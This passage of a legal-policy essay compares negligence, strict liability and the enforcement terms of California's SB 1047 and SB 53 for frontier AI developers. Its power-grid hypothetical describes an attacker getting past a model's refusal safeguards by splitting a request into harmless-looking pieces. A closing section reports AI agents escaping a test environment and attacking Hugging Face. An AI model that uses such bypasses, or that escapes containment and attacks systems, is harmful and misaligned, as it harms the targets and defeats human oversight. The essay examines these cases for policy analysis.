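but most of it would fall on the victims, because the company would go bankrupt first. If the model instead causes a $10 million accident that exposes the danger, ordinary damages would be $10 million. Weil's approach could justify punitive damages of around $1 billion, and more if such revealing accidents were themselves unlikely. The difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

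Finally, Weil wanted mandatory liability insurance, with higher minimum coverage for systems with more hazardous capabilities. Insurance would increase the money available to victims. A reckless developer would also have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it before deploying a system.

Weil's May article discussed a version of the bill that still exempted models without hazardous capabilities. He objected that a developer could claim the exemption by reasonable mistake and escape liability. That objection no longer applied once the exemption was removed, but his main objection applies equally to the final text, which still allowed a careful company to avoid paying for a disaster. The final text also based punitive damages on section 3294, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, whereas Weil had asked for damages based on the size of the risk.

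### The case for keeping negligence

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, largely agrees with Weil that little is known about how to make AI safe, but he draws a different conclusion. Strict liability encourages a company to use what it knows about preventing harm, but if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, Choi argues, it only penalizes them. He accepts that strict liability is still the better policy if one thinks AI is not ready for release.

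The disagreement depends on whether a company can improve safety by spending more on research. If so, Weil's incentive is useful even though nobody yet knows what the research will find. Otherwise, his rule mainly discourages release.

Choi prefers negligence because it focuses on what a system's builders did. He called SB 1047's duty of care a step in that direction, but said courts could hear negligence claims without it. He also suggested that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, might suit AI better than reasonable care. A doctor who follows an established school of practice meets that standard even if most other doctors disagree. Customary care would give developers more certainty than SB 1047, under which a court could have found a whole industry careless. But it would also protect bad customs, which could form quickly with so few frontier developers.

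Ball's 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional also favors negligence over strict liability. He argues that the expansion of American product liability in the mid-20th century drove up insurance costs and pushed useful products, including vaccines, off the market. One of his examples is a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a spill of the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. The example is weak evidence against strict liability in particular, because a jury can be wrong about the cause of an illness under either rule. In August 2024, Ball had feared that SB 1047 would amount to strict liability in practice. The 2025 essay describes reasonable care as "much more lenient" and acknowledges that the bill's supporters wanted it.

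Ramakrishnan gives the most detailed reply to Weil. He mainly objects that AI developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, general strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. But the developer would earn only subscription fees from the thousands of students who used their skills honestly, so it would have reason to make the model less helpful. Weil has proposed subsidies for socially valuable AI, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could direct them precisely enough to correct millions of such decisions.

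Restricting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid the problem in the programming example. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. As more companies build powerful models, the activity may also become too common to qualify as abnormally dangerous. These are obstacles for judges, but a legislature could remove them by statute.

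He also thinks strict liability can work badly when a company could go bankrupt. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company had been careful because it chose the safer release, and the company would then avoid liability.

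This is a strong objection to strict liability alone, but a weaker one to Weil's full proposal. Insurance would not help much in the example, since no policy would cover the difference between $1 trillion and $5 trillion. Punitive damages could help, but only if an accident revealed the risk before the disaster happened. The more dangerous release would then lead to a larger award.

In a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" when no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing an AI model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. SB 1047's ban on release would have made the same principle explicit for AI.

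### A power-grid attack under each rule

A hypothetical case shows where the rules differ. A company sells online access to a covered model that it trained to refuse help with cyberattacks. An attacker gets around this safeguard by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The model writes working code and precise instructions, and the attacker uses them to destroy $600 million worth of equipment in a California power grid.

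| | Common-law negligence | SB 1047 | Weil's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The utility | The attorney general | The utility |
| Must the plaintiff prove carelessness? | Yes | Yes, under the duty of care | No |
| Connection to the attack | The company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the damage | The model materially enabled the attack | The model's dangerous capabilities caused the damage |
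| If the company knew of the bypass and ignored it | Probably liable, if the judge finds a duty | Probably liable | Liable |
| If nobody could have found the bypass beforehand | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless the court read the ban on release strictly | Liable |

Under common-law negligence, the utility would first have to persuade the judge that the company owed it a duty despite the attacker's crime. The company would argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, and a company that trained its model to refuse such requests would struggle to claim that it hadn't expected them.

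The utility would also have to show that better safeguards would have made a difference. The company might reply that the attacker would have found another bypass or used another model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be fairly lenient about this requirement if the evidence of carelessness is strong. Businesses that lost sales in the blackout but suffered no physical damage would find it harder to recover damages, because negligence law usually does not compensate purely economic losses.

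Under SB 1047, the attorney general would not have had to argue that the company had a duty. The $600 million in damage exceeded the $500 million threshold, and the model gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The company could have argued that the instructions were easily available to the public, but this would have been difficult if an ordinary person could not have assembled them. The main dispute would have been whether the company took reasonable care with its safeguards.

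If an attack had caused only $400 million in damage, it would probably not have counted as a critical harm. The attorney general could still have argued that the company had carelessly risked one, because Section 22603 required care to prevent critical harms, and a company could breach that duty even if none occurred.

Under Weil's rule, the utility would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the damage came from the kind of danger that justified strict liability. It would not need to find out what the company knew about the bypass. The company's insurer would then pay, up to the policy limit. If the attack showed that the model could have disabled the grid across the whole country, the company might also owe punitive damages for that risk.

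The company would probably have to pay under all three rules if it had ignored a known bypass. The choice of rule matters most when the company was careful and the attack succeeded anyway.

### Later bills

California has since clarified its existing tort law without adopting strict liability. AB 316, a 2025 bill that is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The staff analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a theoretical defense that nobody appeared to have used in California. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. AB 316 would make little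 difference in the power-grid case, because a human directed the attack.

Rhode Island legislators considered a bill, S0358, that was closer to Weil's approach. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, it would let people injured by a model they had not used sue its developer if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. The developer might then be liable even if it had been careful.

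Lessig supported a different approach in April 2025, when he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter, published by Fathom (2025), in favor of California's SB 813. Under that bill, the attorney general would accredit independent organizations to develop safety standards, and developers who chose to participate would receive "certain legal protections".

This fits awkwardly with Lessig's argument in The Nation that there was no good reason to exempt software developers from the ordinary duty of care. He could answer that developers would have to earn the protection by meeting an outside standard. But depending on its terms, the protection could weaken the claims of injured strangers, who would not have agreed to it, just as they had not agreed to a software license.

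### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best form of tort liability for AI, but he doesn't think tort liability is enough. A company that investigates its model's dangers can use the research to show that it took care. But the research may also provide evidence that the model caused harm and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that it not investigate too closely. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test their products and report what they find.

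Strict liability would not solve this problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages. It might make part of the problem worse. If the company in the power-grid case had published its model's weights, it would have had no logs of the attacker's requests, and the utility might never have proved which model he used. A company can therefore reduce its chance of losing a lawsuit by choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold that choice against the company.

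Ramakrishnan concludes that governments must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and must empower independent people to check the developers' work. He has changed his mind since September 2024, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal, five days before Newsom's veto, that command-and-control regulation might be premature and that the law should build on tort. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

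His article is about tort law in general, but SB 1047 contained much of what he recommends, combining a duty of care with required testing, record-keeping and outside audits. Ball thought this combination was dangerous because the bill required each developer to assess every year how its protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm. He warned in Hyperdimensional that the state "can and will" use that assessment against the company.

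He was probably right, since the statement would have gone to the same official who could sue. But the bill would have made it harder for a company to protect itself by staying ignorant, because failing to test would have been a violation and the rigor of its investigation would have counted toward reasonable care. A company could still have run shallow tests and written a bland statement. The outside auditor would have been the main check on that.

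## What the attorney general could do, and when

If an audit or an annual statement had revealed a problem, the attorney general would have had to decide whether to sue. Section 22606(a) of the bill listed what the state could recover. Some remedies were available as soon as a company broke a rule, and others only if someone had suffered harm or was about to. Legislators changed these conditions in the summer of 2024, and some commentators misread the amended version.

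### The remedies

The table compares the June 2024 enforcement section with the final bill from the California Legislature.

| Remedy | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Any violation from 2026 | A violation from 2026 that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety |
| Injunction | Only after harm, or if there was an imminent risk | Any violation |
| Deletion of the model | Same condition as an injunction, and only for violations from 2026 | Not listed |
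| Full shutdown | Listed | Not listed |
| Damages | To "persons aggrieved" | Listed, with no recipient named |
| Attorney's fees and costs | Not listed | Any violation |

A civil penalty is a fine that a court can impose without a criminal conviction. Under the final bill, the state could seek one from a developer if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft. The violation did not have to cause a critical harm, so $2 million of property damage would have been enough. An imminent risk to public safety was also enough, but the bill did not define "imminent". The word would probably cover a company that knew a customer was about to attack a water system and left the account open, but it would be hard to apply to a model that might help somebody build a weapon in two years.

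Cloud companies and auditors faced smaller penalties, which the state could seek without showing harm. The maximum for a cloud company's first violation was $50,000.

An **injunction** is a court order to do or stop doing something. The final bill allowed one for any violation. It also allowed declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires of a company without ordering it to act.

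Legislators had in effect swapped the conditions for penalties and injunctions. In June, the bill would have let the state fine a company for any violation but get an injunction only if there was harm or an imminent risk. By the end of August, the bill required harm or an imminent risk for a fine but not for an injunction.

They also removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. In its July letter, Anthropic had called deletion an extreme remedy, because it could destroy an asset that took enormous time and money to create. The company wanted courts to be able to order "full securing" instead, which meant deleting all but a few copies of the weights and storing those under tight security. The final bill mentioned neither option. But a court could still have ordered a company to stop using a model that violated the ban on release, which would have amounted to a shutdown if the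 model ran on the company's own servers. The bill also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so it did not clearly rule out deletion.

The state could claim damages only after harm, and punitive damages only if it also proved malice, oppression or fraud. The final text did not specify whose losses the attorney general could claim, or whether the victims would receive the money. The state could recover attorney's fees even if no harm had occurred, so a company might have had to pay the state's lawyers in a case that ended only in an injunction.

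### How large the penalties were

The maximum civil penalty for a developer was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, that gives

0.10 × $150 million = $15 million

0.30 × $150 million = $45 million

These amounts are 3% and 9% of the $500 million damage threshold for a critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have reached that threshold only if the model's computing cost at least $5 billion.

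The comparison makes the bill look weaker than it was, because after a disaster the state could also have claimed damages. The cap on penalties mattered most when a violation created an imminent risk but nobody was hurt. If a company had skipped some safety tests, launched its $150 million model six weeks early and earned an extra $40 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been well below that gain. The state might have sought more than one penalty if the company had broken several rules, but the bill did not explain how to count violations.

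Weil objected to basing the penalty on training cost, which he called precise but "conceptually ill-suited." He accepted that training costs are easy to calculate and give some idea of how large a penalty must be to influence a developer. But he wanted to tie the amount to some measure of the risk that a model will hurt people, because that risk may be "only weakly correlated" with what the model cost to train.

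Weil wrote in May, when the ceiling depended on all nonlabor training costs, but his objection applies equally to the final text. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million for a $1 billion general assistant with strong safeguards and $15 million for a $150 million model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. A court could have fined the safer company less than the maximum, but it could not have fined the more dangerous company more than $15 million.

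His alternative would be harder to apply, because lawyers can establish the cost of computing from records but would have to argue about the probability of a catastrophe. A law could address this by keeping training cost as the starting point and letting a court exceed it when the evidence of danger was strong, but the bill had no such provision.

### Could the state act before a catastrophe?

After the August amendments, Carissa Véliz wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophic event. Marcus agreed that the bill could now basically be used only after "something really bad happens".

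Section 22606(a) let the attorney general sue over any violation of the bill, including a failure to take reasonable care, and ask for an injunction before any harm occurred. But in August the state lost the power to fine a developer for careless practices that had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk. That loss mattered because a company that expects only an order to improve has less reason to improve beforehand.

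Anthropic understood the change correctly. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its remaining concerns included the attorney general's broad authority to enforce the entire bill through injunctions, including before any harm. It called this power much narrower than the earlier enforcement provisions but "still a vector for overreach".

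Calvin had already given the sponsors' answer in his overview of the amendments. He wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary".

A private party asking for an injunction must normally show irreparable injury, but California courts make it easier for public bodies. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought to enforce an ordinance that expressly provided for injunctions. The state's supreme court held that if the county would probably win the case, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. SB 1047 also expressly provided for injunctions, so the attorney general could have relied on the same presumption.

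A developer would still have had some protection. The state would have had to show that it would probably prove a violation. A company forced to withdraw its main product could often show grave harm, and the judge would then have had to compare the actual harm to each side.

If a company had started training without a safety and security protocol, a judge could simply have ordered it to write one. If the state considered an existing protocol inadequate, the judge would have had to decide, before any accident had exposed a flaw, what reasonable care required. Anthropic's worry about overreach is much more convincing in the second case.

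### Deterrence or early enforcement

In its July letter, Anthropic argued against **pre-harm enforcement**, meaning state legal action before any harm occurs. The company wanted legislators to rely mainly on deterrence, by making developers pay if they caused a catastrophe and letting them work out how to avoid one. It argued that developers know their own models best and can change their methods faster than a state can change its rules, and that this approach wouldn't require a new agency. The company thought even people who doubted the risk could accept the arrangement, since they could skip precautions they considered pointless "at their own peril".

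The risk in that last argument extends to the victims of a catastrophe, who would have had no say in the decision. The threat of liability is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Weil hoped to correct this problem with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. An injunction could instead stop the release before anyone was hurt and while the developer was still solvent.

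Ketan Ramakrishnan pointed out to Marcus that tort law cannot deter developers who do not know it applies to them. Ramakrishnan therefore saw considerable value in a bill that mostly clarified their existing duties.

Acting early requires the state to recognize the danger in advance, and it may be wrong about which precautions work, as Anthropic warned. A mistaken injunction could delay a useful model or force a company to adopt a worse safeguard than the one it had chosen.

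But the company accepted some early enforcement. Its July proposal would have let the state act if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk. The disagreement was over whether the state should be able to challenge the content of a protocol before harm occurred. The final bill allowed this, but only through an injunction unless the risk was imminent. This seems a defensible compromise, since a mistaken injunction can be costly but, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed.

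### State guidance and audits

Anthropic and Dean Ball worried that the state could influence developers without suing them. By January 2027 and every year after, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the bill's duties. Developers would only have had to consider the guidance, but the agency would also have written binding rules for the auditors who checked developers' compliance.

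In its August letter, Anthropic described how these powers might combine. Auditors had to assess whether the developer met all its safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. An auditor unsure what reasonable care meant might rely on the state's guidance and report any departure from it. The developer could reject the auditor's recommendations but had to send the report to the attorney general, who could then seek an injunction. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but thought the wording was ambiguous enough to raise concerns. It also feared that badly designed audits would neglect the most important safety questions.

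Ball thought the amendments had changed little. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that the planned regulator still existed "in all but name". He accepted that annual audits might be a good idea in the long run, but thought creating a market for AI auditing was a job for the federal government.

The worry about audits is reasonable. Auditors could also be fined for recklessly breaking the auditing rules, so following the official guidance closely would have been the safe choice. But both the guidance and the auditing rules had to be consistent with guidance from federal bodies, which limited how far California could depart from it. The timing was also awkward, because audits were to begin in 2026 but the agency had until January 2027 to write the rules for them.

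### Who could sue

Only the attorney general could bring a civil action under section 22606 of the bill. Employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction under a separate section, but people injured by a model had no right to sue under the bill.

Private plaintiffs could still have relied on negligence per se in an ordinary negligence claim. Under California Evidence Code section 669, carelessness is presumed if violating a statute caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. That might have helped the victims of a catastrophe, but a firm that lost $2 million in a minor cyberattack would have had more difficulty because SB 1047 was aimed at critical harms.

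### SB 53

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

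The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic had requested that period in place of the 72 hours in SB 1047.

SB 53 contains no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no requirement for an independent audit. Its closest equivalent to SB 1047's duty is an unenforceable introductory finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

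Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a $150 million model, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $15 million for a first violation. But the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework without showing harm or an imminent risk.

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal but leaves out its most important part, the clause that would have made the quality of a company's plan count toward its liability for a catastrophe. Companies choose the content of their plans, and the state checks that they publish them, follow them and describe them honestly. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising very little.

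New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although an incident can qualify on other grounds. Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

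SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly, without requiring an injury. A covered model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of technical controls could qualify if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. If the OpenAI models were large enough to be covered, the company would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would have violated SB 1047's duty of care. The ban on release did not apply to reasonable evaluation, so the attorney general would probably have relied on the duty to take reasonable care to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is far less harm than mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so the attorney general would have had to show that the same poor containment could have led to far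 worse harm.

California sued OpenAI anyway. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is close to an accusation of negligence, but the suit does not depend on a special duty of care for AI developers.

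OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards with more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, so Anthropic's concern about injunctions before a catastrophe remains even without SB 1047. But the financial penalties are much smaller. The attorney general is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 6,000 penalties would equal the $15 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a single violation involving a $150 million model.
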